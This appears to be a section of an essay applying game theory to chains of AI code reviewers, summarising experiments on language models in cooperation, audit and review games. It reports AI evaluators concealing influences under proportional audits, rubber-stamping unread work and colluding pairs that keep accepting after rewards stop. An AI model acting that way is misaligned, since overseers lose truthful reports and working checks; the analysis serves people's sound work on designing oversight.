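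The reviewer must also benefit from what later submitters do. If training rewards each review separately, and later submitters' behaviour doesn't affect that reward, every review is like the last round. A submitter would then run tests only if it believed the reviewer was more likely honest than not. Changing the model causes another problem, because the old version's record of strictness may be weak evidence about the new one. Kreps (1990), in *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory*, separated the identity that holds a reputation from the entity behind it, so that the reputation can outlast the entity. A product name might carry a reputation across a series of models if whoever trains each version would lose something by damaging the name.

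A single coding agent that submits every change can build a reputation of its own. Suppose it might be a stubborn type that would skip tests even if the reviewer were certain to send its work back. Kreps and Wilson solve a version of this game with very many small rounds. With the payoffs above, the two sides are evenly matched when the probability that the submitter is stubborn is the square root of the probability that the reviewer is honest, for example 10 per cent and 1 per cent. Ordinary types on both sides then hold out for a while, each hoping that the other will give in first, and neither expects to gain anything overall. So the reviewer's reputation may not deter a single persistent submitter from skipping tests, even if it would deter a hundred different submitters.

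### Claim, challenge and test

Doubts about the facts can have the opposite effect and destroy honest reporting. An operator who can't judge a piece of work may know two parties who can. In 1988, the economists John Moore and Rafael Repullo showed how to get such parties to tell the truth for almost any purpose, if the truth is common knowledge between them. One party makes a claim, and the other may challenge it. A challenge tests the first party with a choice that it would make differently if its claim were false.

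*Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations* (Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2012) explains this with a buyer and a seller. The buyer values a good at 14 if its quality is high and at 10 if its quality is low. Both want the price to equal that value, but no court can observe the quality, so they agree on the following procedure.

1. The buyer says "high" or "low". If he says "high", he pays 14 and the procedure ends.
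2. If he says "low", the seller may accept this, in which case he pays 10, or challenge it.
3. If she challenges, the buyer pays a fine of 9 and may then buy the good for 6. If he accepts, the seller receives both the 6 and the fine. If he refuses, she also pays a fine of 9, and a coin toss decides who gets the good.

The offer at 6 tests whether the buyer has lied. If he has lied about a high-quality good, he gains 14 − 6 = 8 by accepting and 14/2 = 7 by refusing, so he accepts. If the quality really is low, he gains 4 by accepting and 5 by refusing, so he refuses. The seller therefore gains by challenging a lie, which brings her 15 instead of 10, but she would pay a fine for challenging a true claim. The buyer foresees that lying about a high-quality good would leave him with 14 − 9 − 6 = −1, while telling the truth would leave him with 0, so honesty is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium.

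### How a small doubt breaks the procedure

Now suppose the seller and the buyer no longer observe the quality directly. High and low quality are equally likely, and each party receives a private signal of which it is. The seller's signal is wrong about once in a hundred times and the buyer's once in ten thousand, so when the signals disagree, the buyer's is almost always correct.

A seller who sees a high signal is 99 per cent sure that the quality is high. If the buyer then says "low" and she believes that buyers are honest, she concludes that he saw a low signal and becomes 99.5 per cent sure that the quality is low. She expects him to refuse the offer at 6, so she doesn't challenge. A buyer who has seen a high signal can predict this, so he says "low" and gets a good worth 14 for 10. Honesty therefore can't be an equilibrium, because this buyer does better by lying when the seller trusts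 him to be honest.

Making both signals more accurate doesn't solve the problem, because the procedure fails due to how much more accurate the buyer's signal is than the seller's. If the seller's error rate were one in ten thousand and the buyer's one in a hundred million, hearing "low" would make the seller even surer that her own signal was wrong. Aghion and colleagues also show that, with signals like these, no sequence of equilibria approaches full honesty as the doubt disappears, even with some random lying.

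With a different pattern of errors, where the low signal is usually correct when the buyer's and seller's signals disagree, there is an equilibrium in which the buyer always says "low" and the seller never challenges. If she did challenge, the buyer could take this as a mistake by a seller who had seen a low signal. He would then believe that the quality was low and refuse the offer, leaving her with a fine. She therefore stays quiet, and the buyer pays 10 for every good. Under common knowledge, he could not interpret the challenge this way, because he would know for certain what she had seen.

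Their general result covers any procedure with finitely many stages and possible messages. If the procedure achieves a goal that is not Maskin monotonic when the facts are common knowledge, then some arbitrarily small doubts about the facts create an equilibrium with the wrong outcome. A goal is Maskin monotonic if an outcome that is right in one situation stays right in any other situation where nobody ranks it lower against the alternatives. The pricing goal fails this condition. A sale at 10 is right when the quality is low. When the quality is high, neither party ranks that sale lower against the alternatives, but the right price is 14.

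The goal of approving sound code and rejecting flawed code also fails if the evaluators care only about their pay, because their preferences are then the same whether or not the code is sound. Even the original procedure would have no difference in preferences to test. It would need someone in the buyer's position, such as a team that has to run the code and whose choices depend on whether it works.

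### Buyers and sellers in the laboratory

Aghion, Fehr and colleagues (2018), in *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*, tested a procedure of this kind on 348 students in Melbourne. The good was worth 70 or 20 to the buyer, and the agreed price was half the value he announced. Buyer and seller each saw a ball drawn from a container of 20 balls, where red signalled the high value and blue the low one. In the treatment without noise, all 20 balls had the correct colour. In the other treatments, one or two balls had the wrong colour, so signals were wrong 5 or 10 per cent of the time. Each student played ten rounds without noise and ten with one level of noise.

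| Signals that were wrong | Buyers with a high signal who said "low" | Sellers with a high signal who challenged "low" | Sellers with a low signal who challenged "low" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.8% | 93.4% | 4.8% |
| 5% | 45.9% | 85.2% | 20.7% |
| 10% | 52.2% | 88.6% | 18.8% |

In further sessions with only 1 per cent noise, buyers lied about as often as with 5 per cent. A very small doubt therefore had a large effect, as the theory suggests, but the details of the theory match the results less closely. If buyers care only about money, then in the equilibrium the researchers considered most plausible, sellers make false challenges and buyers tell the truth. To explain the additional lies, the researchers assume that some buyers will give up money to punish a seller who challenges them.

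Almost a third of buyers lied even without noise, although sellers nearly always challenged the lies. In follow-up sessions without noise, the researchers paid buyers for accurate predictions of how sellers would respond. On average, buyers expected sellers to challenge a true "high" 30 per cent of the time and a lie 59 per cent of the time. Sellers actually challenged a true "high" 9 per cent of the time and a lie 85 per cent of the time.

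These errors are large enough to make lying look more profitable than honesty. A truthful buyer with a high signal gets 35 if the seller accepts his claim and loses 25 if she challenges it. A liar gets 60 if she accepts and 20 if she challenges. Given how sellers actually behaved, honesty earned about 30 on average and lying about 26. If sellers had behaved as the average buyer expected, honesty would have earned about 17 and lying about 37. Most of the buyers who told the truth held beliefs under which lying would have paid better, so they seem to have been honest for reasons other than money.

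Aghion, Fehr and colleagues then removed the sellers' power to challenge a claim of "high". Once the students had some experience, this reduced lying to 7 per cent without noise and 27 per cent with 10 per cent noise. Much of the lying without noise had therefore come from fear of false accusations. AI reviewers could similarly misreport flaws if their operator lets an auditor penalise correct reports, even if the auditor rarely does so.

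### Two repairs

The first repair is to argue that the troublesome doubts are often unrealistic. In *Robustness of subgame perfect implementation*, a Bank of England working paper, Eccles and Wegner (2016) assume that players know their own preferences and are uncertain only about other players' preferences. They prove that, under this assumption, procedures in which two players move once each, in sequence, always still work when there are small doubts, while longer procedures often do not.

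In one example, a firm offers a worker either a high or a low wage, and workers with a good alternative accept only the high one. If workers know their alternatives and the firm is nearly certain what they are, it offers almost every worker the lowest wage that worker would accept. But if the firm knows more about a worker's alternatives than the worker does, there is another equilibrium in which it pays everyone the high wage. A low offer would make workers suspect that they could do better elsewhere, so they would refuse it.

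This doesn't fix the buyer and seller's procedure, which has three stages. It failed even though the buyer already knew his own valuation almost perfectly. The assumption may not suit AI evaluators either. A reviewer may know its own reward scheme perfectly, but if the reward depends on how the code later performs, an earlier report can change its view of which verdict would earn the most.

The second repair changes the procedure so that both parties report at the same time. It comes from *Getting Dynamic Implementation to Work* (2023), by Yi-Chun Chen, Richard Holden, Takashi Kunimoto, Yifei Sun and Tom Wilkening. If the reports agree, the procedure ends. If they disagree, a second stage tests which report was right and sets fines accordingly. The seller now reports before she hears the buyer's claim, so his claim can't make her doubt what she saw. If she is 99 per cent sure that the quality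 is high, she reports high quality, and a buyer who says "low" can expect a test.

In their experiments, this procedure did well at getting people to tell the truth, both with and without uncertainty about the good's value. It also led both parties to invest efficiently when they had to do so before trading. The general result of Aghion and colleagues still implies that no finite procedure of this sort can withstand every small doubt. But the redesign suggests that an operator can avoid the most damaging doubts by collecting two evaluators' reports before either sees the other's.

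### Seventeen messages are not enough

Doubts can also be about what others know, and confirming a fact many times may not remove them. The economist Ariel Rubinstein showed this in 1989 with the electronic mail game. In a version with two reviewers, both normally do quick reviews. Occasionally a security alert makes deep reviews worthwhile, but only if both reviewers do one, in which case each earns 1. A reviewer that does a deep review alone loses 2, and one that does a quick review during an alert earns 0. When there is no alert, both earn 1 from quick reviews.

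Only reviewer 1 learns of an alert directly. Its computer then sends a message to reviewer 2's computer. Each computer automatically confirms every message it receives, including confirmations, until a message gets lost. Each message has a 1 per cent chance of being lost. Each reviewer sees how many messages its own computer has sent.

If reviewer 2's computer has sent nothing, there is probably no alert, so reviewer 2 does a quick review. If reviewer 1's computer has sent one message and received no confirmation, either the message or the confirmation got lost. The first is slightly more likely, at 50.25 per cent, because a confirmation can get lost only if the message arrived. Reviewer 2 is therefore more likely than not to do a quick review, and a deep review would earn reviewer 1 at most 0.4975 − 2 × 0.5025, or about −0.51. So reviewer 1 does a quick review too. A reviewer whose computer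 has sent two messages faces the same odds about whether the other's has sent one or two. The same reasoning applies to every higher number, so both reviewers ignore the alert however many messages get through.

At this loss rate, there is an 84 per cent chance that at least 17 messages arrive. Both reviewers then know about the alert, know that the other knows, and so on through many levels. Rubinstein himself found it hard to believe that a person who saw the number 17 on the screen would still act as though there were no alert. The prediction that they would relies on as many steps of reasoning as there are messages, and the students in the hill-charging experiment struggled with two or three.

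A single broadcast would do better than the exchange of messages. Suppose that each reviewer independently has a 1 per cent chance of missing it and that nobody sends confirmations. A reviewer that hears the broadcast is 99 per cent sure that the other heard it too. If it expects the other to respond, a deep review earns it 0.99 − 0.02 = 0.97 on average. The game theorists Dov Monderer and Dov Samet call this common p-belief, which means that everyone believes a fact with probability at least p, everyone believes with probability at least p that everyone does, and so on. The broadcast achieves this for p = 0.99. The exchange of messages can't achieve it for any p above one half, because the last reviewer to send a message always thinks it more likely than not that the message never arrived.

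Common p-belief is enough for two reviewers that act at the same time, but not for the buyer and seller, who act in turn. Aghion and colleagues point out that the quality of the good is common p-belief, with p close to 1, before anyone speaks. The problem arises when the seller hears "low" and revises her beliefs.

### Beliefs that can support either prediction

Kreps and Wilson suspected that, by choosing the right small uncertainty, "one can get out of a game-theoretic analysis whatever one wishes". In 2007, Jonathan Weinstein and Muhamet Yildiz proved a precise statement of this sort. Their theorem concerns rationalizable actions, which are those that remain after repeatedly eliminating every action that is not a best reply to anything the other players might still do. It assumes that, for every action, the players can imagine payoffs that would make it best no matter what the others did.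 Under this assumption, for any player and any of that player's rationalizable actions, there is a nearby type of the player for which that action is the only rationalizable one. The type's beliefs about payoffs, about others' beliefs, and so on up to any chosen level, can be as close as desired to the original player's.

For example, suppose two reviewers are paid for agreeing with each other, on the same terms as in the three-reviewer chain. If a reviewer is sure that the other will check, it does best to check too. If it is sure that the other will say "sound" without checking, it does best to do the same. Both plans are therefore rationalizable.

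Suppose that both reviewers are ordinary, that each is sure of this, that each is sure the other is sure, and so on for fifty levels, but that the beliefs at level 51 refer to a reviewer of the honest type. That imagined reviewer checks. A reviewer who was sure of facing it would check too, as would one who was sure of facing that reviewer, and so on up to the two real reviewers, who both check. If the reviewer imagined at level 51 instead always says "sound" without checking, the same steps lead both real reviewers to rubber-stamp. An operator who measured their beliefs perfectly through fifty levels would find no difference between the two cases.

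Language models are unlikely to hold beliefs this deep, and the theorem doesn't show that such beliefs are common. But it does mean that an operator can't choose between the two predictions by assuming that almost everyone knows the payoffs. As Kreps and Wilson conceded, game theory doesn't help in choosing the initial doubts, so the operator needs evidence of what the evaluators expect from one another.

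### Which predictions survive small doubts

A prediction is safe from Weinstein and Yildiz's nearby types when every evaluator has only one rationalizable action. The three-reviewer chain with flat pay for the last reviewer nearly meets this condition. Reviewer 3 is worse off if it checks, whatever it believes. Reviewer 2's threshold for checking is 75 per cent, and doubts of one in a thousand are far below that, so the pessimistic prediction for this chain is quite robust.

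The optimistic prediction is also robust if a known outcome determines the last reviewer's pay. Suppose it is common knowledge that every reviewer has a 10 per cent chance of being a lazy type that always says "sound". A 90 per cent chance that the next reviewer will check is above the same threshold, so the other reviewers all check, however long the chain is. The doubt doesn't build up from stage to stage, because each reviewer cares only about whether the next one will check. If the chance of a lazy type is 30 per cent, however, every reviewer whose pay depends on the next one stops checking. An operator should calculate how much doubt each stage can tolerate and compare this with the likely amount. Planted tests work regardless of how much doubt there is about the other evaluators.

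Predictions are less certain when evaluators have to interpret one another's moves. The seller gave up a correct and fairly reliable signal because of what the buyer said, and a reviewer that reads a confident earlier review might do the same. Hiding the earlier review prevents this. If a reviewer must see it, the operator needs to know whether the reviewer considers itself or the earlier reviewer better informed, and how often each is wrong.

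Small doubts about a reviewer's incentives also matter more when the reviewer has a long public record, because an ordinary reviewer then has a reason to imitate an honest one. An operator could remove this effect by assigning each job to an anonymous reviewer with no visible history. That reviewer's behaviour would be easier to predict, but we would expect it to approve untested work unless its pay gave it another reason to check.

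## Whether AI evaluators follow their stage incentives

Finding out whether a language model acts on its stage incentive requires experiments. Researchers have mostly used short games with the payoffs written into the prompt, because they can then derive a definite prediction from theory. Points in a prompt are a weak incentive, since nothing happens to the model if it loses them. But researchers can still use the games to test whether a model acts as though the points mattered and whether it can work out how to earn more.

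### Cooperation in the last round

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) uses the standard version, in which each player earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other gets nothing. Defecting earns more whatever the other player does, so a player that cares only about its points defects in the last round of a repeated game. By backward induction, it also defects in every earlier round.

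Affonso tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. The prompts gave the number of rounds and the full history, and labeled the options with neutral letters. The table shows how often some of the models cooperated in ten-round games.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0% |
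| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

These rates pool four versions of the prisoner's dilemma with other cooperation games, such as paying into a shared fund, so the rates for the prisoner's dilemma alone may differ. People typically cooperate 10 to 20 per cent of the time in the last round.

Only GPT-5 Nano plays roughly as backward induction predicts from start to finish, but playing that way doesn't always earn the most points. One of the opponents was tit-for-tat, a fixed strategy that cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Over ten rounds of the standard game against it, always defecting, as backward induction predicts, earns 14 points, always cooperating earns 30, and cooperating until a final defection earns 32. Gemini 3 Pro's average pattern is closest to the last of these. This pattern resembles that of the ordinary reviewer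 that examines untested changes to protect its reputation and stops when no submitters remain.

Claude Opus 4.6 seems to follow much the same rule in round 10 as in earlier rounds. Over whole games, it cooperated 93 per cent of the time after the other player cooperated and 5 per cent of the time after a defection. Its last-round cooperation rate of 57 per cent therefore probably depends a good deal on which opponents Affonso chose. The larger models faced only fixed strategies, once each per game, and the figure for Opus 4.6 comes from 72 games.

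### Models in the centipede game

In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026) gave eight models two six-move versions of the centipede game. The pot starts at 40 and grows by 40 with each pass, and a player who takes gets three quarters of it. If the last player passes, both players get nothing in one version and split the pot equally in the other. The last player earns more by taking in either version, so backward induction predicts that the first player takes on the first move.

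In the equal-split version, GPT-5.1 passed at every move, including the last, when there was no later move to predict. GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released less than six months later, took at every move from the third onwards. At most moves, GPT-5.4 Nano, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-31B took almost every time.

Those last three models look the most rational, but GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3.5-9B mostly failed a test of whether they understood the game. A model that simply favours taking will match backward induction without reasoning about the other player. More than 160 people had played each of the same two games. They behaved differently when an equal split was possible, whereas most of the models hardly changed.

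Saponara and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning so they could read the probability of each choice from the first token of the answer. Their results therefore describe immediate responses, and a reviewer that reasons at length before reporting might choose differently.

### When an upgrade changes the type

The change from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 is one of several large shifts between versions. In Affonso's cooperation games, GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50 per cent of the time, GPT-4.1 Mini 39 per cent and GPT-5 Mini 6 per cent. Across Google's Flash models, cooperation rose from 8 per cent for Gemini 2.0 to 29 per cent for 2.5 and 57 per cent for 3. An operator could not safely extrapolate either trend, because GPT-5.4 cooperated twice as often as GPT-5.3, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated much less than Gemini 3 Pro.

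Models with similar average cooperation rates can also behave differently in the last round. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 cooperated 69 and 71 per cent of the time overall, but 32 and 59 per cent of the time in the last round. An operator that compared only the averages would miss the difference that matters most for the final oversight stage.

An upgrade can disrupt a chain even if the new version is as careful as the old one. In the three-reviewer chain, reviewer 2 checks only if it thinks reviewer 3 is more than 75 per cent likely to check. Suppose reviewer 3 has checked 90 per cent of its jobs and the operator then upgrades it. Reviewer 2 thinks the new version is equally likely to check 90 per cent or 50 per cent of the time, so its estimate falls to 70 per cent and it starts to rubber-stamp. The operator could prevent this by running planted tests on the new version and announcing the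 results to all the reviewers.

Asking the new version about its values may be less useful. Saponara and colleagues gave their models a standard questionnaire that measures how much a person cares about what others receive. GPT-5.4's answers changed from self-interested to generous when the prompt asked it to predict a participant's choices instead of making its own. Across models, the answers showed no relationship with how each model played the centipede game.

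Assigning preferences worked better. When a model was given a real participant's questionnaire answers in the prompt and instructed to act accordingly, more generous answers generally made it pass more often. An operator may therefore find it easier to influence a reviewer's goals through the prompt than to discover its existing goals.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have since replaced all of their models from these two studies with newer ones, including Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 and GPT-6. The rates changed so much between earlier versions that they are weak evidence of how the current models would play.

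### Three reasons to depart from the prediction

A model may depart from the prediction because it has goals other than those the payoffs describe, such as fairness. It may also fail to work out which choice earns the most. Or it may not believe the stated rules, for instance that round 10 is the last or that anybody will award the points. An operator needs to know which explanation is right, because each calls for a different remedy. The table shows how three changes to a task would help distinguish the explanations.

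| Change to the task | If the model has different goals | If it can't work out the incentives | If it doesn't believe the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell it to maximise its own reward | Moves towards the prediction | Little change | Little change |
| List what each choice earns | Little change | Moves towards the prediction | Little change |
| Show it that the operator has kept to the rules before | Little change | Little change | Moves towards the prediction |

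Different goals seem the most likely explanation for Claude Opus 4.6's behavior. In the last round of the prisoner's dilemma, a player only has to see that defecting scores 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. A model that can write software should be able to see that. Its reasoning also mentioned fairness and mutual benefit, even in the last round. But Affonso concedes that the model may not be inclined to apply backward induction to cooperation.

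Doubt about the length of the game would have to be quite strong to explain the result. Suppose that the other player is about to cooperate and will copy the model's move if there is an eleventh round. Cooperating now earns the model 2 points less than defecting. If there is another round, having cooperated lets the model earn 5 points instead of 1 by defecting in it, a gain of 4. A model that wanted only points would therefore cooperate in round 10 only if it thought another round was at least 50 per cent likely.

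Current models often suspect that they are being tested, and this form of disbelief is harder to dismiss. A model that thinks somebody is judging its character has a reason to cooperate regardless of the points. Affonso planned versions of the games with different stated goals, which could have helped to separate these explanations, but did not run them at scale.

### Audits that reward concealment

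*How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) largely avoids the question of what models' goals are by telling them to maximise their reward. A model answers a question and then rates, from 0 to 1, how much each part of the input influenced its answer. To audit a rating, a verifier alters the corresponding part three times and records the share of alterations that change the answer. The model loses reward equal to the squared difference between its rating and that share. The verifier lacks the resources to audit every part, and the model loses nothing on unaudited parts.

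Proportional auditing seems a sensible way to concentrate audits on the parts the model rates as important. The chance of an audit rises with the rating, so a part rated 0 is never audited. Under report-independent auditing, the chance is the same whatever the model reports.

Suppose an input has two parts, altering either one changes the answer half the time, and the verifier can audit one part on average. The honest rating for each part is 0.5. Three trials can't give a measured effect of exactly 0.5, so even an honest model loses 0.083 per audit on average. A model that rates both parts 0 would lose 0.333 per audit on average, but under proportional auditing it is never audited. The expected losses are as follows.

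| Audit rule | Both parts rated 0.5 | Both parts rated 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 0.083 | 0 |
| Report-independent | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| Nine tenths proportional, one tenth independent | 0.083 | 0.033 |

Concealment therefore does better than honesty under proportional auditing but worse under report-independent auditing. When auditing mixes the two, rating everything 0 loses 0.333 times the report-independent share, so honesty does better only if that share is above a quarter. The required share is smaller when the effects are clearer, falling to about 4 per cent if altering either part changes the answer nine times in ten.

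Zhang and colleagues first calculated what a perfectly rational agent would report, using the measured effects from 4,000 real cases. Under proportional auditing, 36.9 per cent of the parts had an effect but the agent rated them 0. The other 63.1 per cent appear to have had no effect, which makes 0 their honest rating, so the agent seems to have concealed every effect. Report-independent auditing made it completely honest. Reserving a tenth of the audits made about 98 per cent of its ratings honest, which suggests that most of the effects were clear. When proportional auditing was instead combined with a bonus for reporting influences, the agent overstated the influence of parts that had none.

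They then gave five Qwen and DeepSeek models a menu of possible reports. When the menu listed the expected reward for each report, the models nearly always chose concealment under proportional auditing and honesty under report-independent auditing. When the prompt only described the audit rule, they chose the honest report much less often.

The near-perfect result required only comparing numbers, because the prompt told the models to pick the option with the highest reward shown. Without the numbers, the models had the same goal but had to work out which option served it, and they did poorly. This weakness can make a bad audit rule less harmful, since a model may not notice that the rule rewards concealment, but it also makes a good rule less effective.

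The weakness may not last. When the models played repeated rounds with feedback on their scores, they concealed more under proportional auditing than under report-independent auditing. The difference was clearer for the two strongest models when they played 20 rounds. Zhang and colleagues treat this as evidence only of the direction of the effect.

Code review could easily have the same fault. If an auditor examines only the bugs that a reviewer reports, the reviewer can avoid every audit by reporting nothing. Strulovici's monitors could similarly avoid investigation by closing their cases. An operator can fix this fault in code review by also auditing some approvals chosen at random.

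### Playing against an inspector

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people in an inspection game, where an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employee earns points by predicting the employer's choice, working when an inspection is likely and shirking when it isn't. The models and people all played the employee for 150 rounds against a program that adapted to their choices.

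In a second version, some of the models had to predict the employer's move each round, and their own choice followed from the prediction.

| Player | Rounds worked | Average points per round |
|---|---|---|
| People | 34% | About 27 |
| GPT-5 | 34% | 26.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5% | 18.5 |
| GPT-4.1, predicting first | 47% | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek | 1% | 18.0 |
| DeepSeek, predicting first | 40% | 25.1 |

Without the prediction step, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek shirked in nearly every round, even though an employer that adapts will soon inspect a worker who shirks predictably. The models seem to have failed to work out their incentives; generosity can't explain the shirking. A small change to the prompt largely corrected the failure.

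All three models earned more with the change, but only GPT-4.1 predicted the employer better than chance. DeepSeek did no better than chance and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse, so good predictions were not the main reason for the gain. Across the groups, players that switched between working and shirking more often also tended to earn more, so part of the gain may have come from being harder to predict.

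GPT-5 needed no such help. It also played rock-paper-scissors against programs that reasoned zero, one or two steps about their opponent. It scored higher than people at every level, and its scores rose as the programs reasoned more deeply, while people's fell. Some models can therefore handle the few layers of reasoning that a short chain requires. Sohail and colleagues collected their data in 2025, and newer models have since replaced GPT-5.

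However, the study covers only the player being inspected. A reviewer in the middle of a chain must also decide whether to inspect somebody else, and it may face other language models instead of a fixed program.

### Penalties that adapt to the pipeline

An operator can also build incentives into training, which makes some behaviours more common whether or not the model can work out why they are rewarded. In one scheme for coding pipelines, a solver either submits a solution or abstains, and an auditor can flag what it submits. A flag triggers a slower but more accurate procedure, such as a debate, to decide which of them was right, and the scheme penalises the other. It also checks a small share of unflagged work for errors the auditor missed.

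An algorithm updates the penalties over time by trying small random adjustments and moving the penalties in whichever direction gives better results. In experiments, the best adaptive scheme reduced the solver's false solutions by about 32 per cent compared with the strongest main baseline.

Fixed rewards can stop motivating an auditor as the solver improves. Suppose the auditor loses 1 point for each audit and gains 10 for each correct flag. Auditing is worthwhile only if more than 10 per cent of solutions are false. If the solver's error rate falls from 25 to 5 per cent, the auditor does better by approving everything, and the solver then has less reason to be careful. A reward above 20 points would keep auditing worthwhile. An adaptive scheme could make such an increase without anyone calculating it.

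The 32 per cent reduction may come partly from the solver declining tasks rather than writing better code, since the penalties affected when it abstained. For example, if false attempts fell from 25 to 17 in every 100, the solver might have declined some of the other eight tasks. An operator would also want to know whether the number of correct solutions had fallen. The scheme also assumes that the solver and the auditor don't collude.

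### Reaching equilibrium through experience

Experience may also reduce the need for common knowledge. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, proves that agents that learn about one another in an endlessly repeated game eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium. Each agent starts with a finite list of strategies the others might be using and updates the probability of each by Bayes' rule as it observes their moves. It then draws one strategy at random according to those probabilities and plays the best reply to it. Kang argues that this describes language models better than exact maximisation does, because they produce answers by sampling.

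Replying to a random draw is a mistake if the draw is wrong, but this becomes unimportant as the agent learns. Kang shows that if payoffs are between 0 and 1, the expected loss, judged by the agent's own beliefs, is at most the probability that two independent draws differ. If the agent gives two strategies probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent, this upper bound is 1 − 0.6² − 0.4² = 0.48. At 99 and 1 per cent, it is about 0.02. Eventually each agent predicts the others accurately and replies almost optimally, which is what an approximate equilibrium requires.

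The main theorem still assumes that the payoffs are common knowledge. In an extension without this assumption, each agent sees only its own payoffs, with random noise, and learns them as it plays. But the payoffs it considers possible must include the true ones, just as the strategies it considers possible must include the one the others are using. The evidence must also eventually rule out any alternatives that would call for a different reply. The theorem excludes some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, and does not limit how long learning may take.

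These conditions are hard for AI reviewers to meet. Suppose two reviewers audit each other indefinitely, and one assumes that the other either always checks or never checks. If the other checks only large changes, the guarantee no longer applies. A reviewer that starts every job in a fresh context can't learn from earlier rounds unless the operator gives it records of them.

The theorem is also consistent with the unravelling results, because its proof assumes an endless future and a chain with a fixed last stage doesn't have one. Even without a last stage, agents may settle on an equilibrium in which nobody checks. Kang shows that agents which predict only the next move and respond to it end up at an equilibrium of the single round, which in the prisoner's dilemma means that both defect. To sustain cooperation, they must consider how their current move will affect later ones.

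Kang tested the theory in five games, with two copies of Qwen3.5-27B playing each other for at least 200 rounds, and reports that the results confirmed it. However, in the version that follows the theorem, the model only had to identify the other player's strategy from a short list. The procedure then simulated a set of possible replies and selected the one that earned the most. An ordinary reviewer would have to work out the best reply itself, and the Qwen and DeepSeek models often failed to do this when they saw only the audit rule.

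## Whether AI evaluators collude, defer or copy misconduct

Like the stages in most models of a chain, the two copies of Qwen in Kang's games were separate players, and each affected the other only through its moves. Real evaluators may also share a history, copy one another's methods, defer to earlier verdicts or assume that somebody else is responsible. Any of these links can lead a chain to approve bad work that its members would have caught alone.

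### Pairs that stop asking for evidence

In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) studied pairs of agents in a game that Shi, Zhang and Yang introduced. In each round, both agents check a Python function against its specification and record whether it has a bug. They exchange short messages, and then each accepts or rejects the other's work. Under the rules, an agent may accept only after reading the other's complete log. But the logs run to thousands of characters and a message holds only 200, so an agent that follows the rules has to reject every time. An agent earns 10 points for accepting correct work or rejecting incorrect work, and the work is usually correct.

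*PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) calculates that, in a longer version of the game, accepting the other agent's work unread earns 8.7 points on average and rejecting it earns 1.3, if that agent is right 87 per cent of the time. The agents start by rejecting, but the feedback repeatedly shows that they were wrong, and most eventually switch to accepting. Across the ten models that Shi and colleagues had tested, both agents accepted unread work in 14 to 85 per cent of rounds.

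These researchers call the behaviour collusion, although it doesn't require a deal like the one in which a neighbour bribes a monitor. Cahyono's GPT-6-Luna pairs never made an explicit agreement. An agent earns more by accepting whatever the other does, and so far the behaviour is what one would expect from their stage incentives.

### After the reward has gone

The agents' behaviour after the incentives change is harder to explain. Cahyono saved each pair's history once both agents had accepted in two rounds, then resumed the same history under different conditions. The table covers 15 pairs of each model and shows how often both agents accepted unread work afterwards.

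| Condition | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents not told | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained 10-point penalty for accepting | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Same penalty, with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops, both memories wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |
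| New pairs that never had a reward | 0% | 0% | 0% |

One DeepSeek agent reasoned: "Note the reward is no longer paid, but still follow protocol. Accept." The protocol required it to reject.

At 87 per cent accuracy, the penalty would reduce the average payoff for accepting to −1.3, while rejecting would still earn 1.3. An agent that understood this change and cared only about points would stop accepting. But when the penalty was unexplained, the agents saw only a lower score and had just four rounds to notice it. Once a message identified the violation, GPT-6-Luna mostly stopped accepting, but the other two mostly continued.

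The last two rows of the table show that these models don't accept unread work by default. Cahyono also checked that the agents weren't just repeating their previous moves. Cahyono took histories cut off before the first joint acceptance, when most verdicts had been rejections, and changed the rule to allow verdicts based on a summary. Of the next 90 verdicts, 88 were acceptances. The agents could still review work. When Cahyono lifted the message limit and planted faulty work, agents that had been colluding accepted only 2 of 135 faulty pieces.

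Without a reward, replacing one agent with a fresh copy ended joint acceptance, because the newcomer always rejected. The remaining agent still accepted unread work in 73 per cent of its verdicts for GPT-6-Luna, 99 per cent for DeepSeek and 56 per cent for Gemini. If the reward continued, the newcomer learned to accept as well. Of the 15 Gemini pairs with one newcomer, 13 reached joint acceptance within five rounds, compared with 4 of 15 pairs in which both agents were fresh.

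Current incentives alone are not enough to predict how a pair will behave. Two pairs can run the same model for the same pay, and one may approve almost everything while the other approves nothing. In Harsanyi's terms, an agent's memory is part of its type. An operator that changes the pay in a running chain may therefore also have to clear the agents' memories. Clearing only part of them is unreliable, since deleting past messages ended joint acceptance for GPT-6-Luna but made no difference to DeepSeek. These results may overstate how long the habit lasts, because Cahyono selected pairs that had started colluding within ten rounds and followed them for only about five more.

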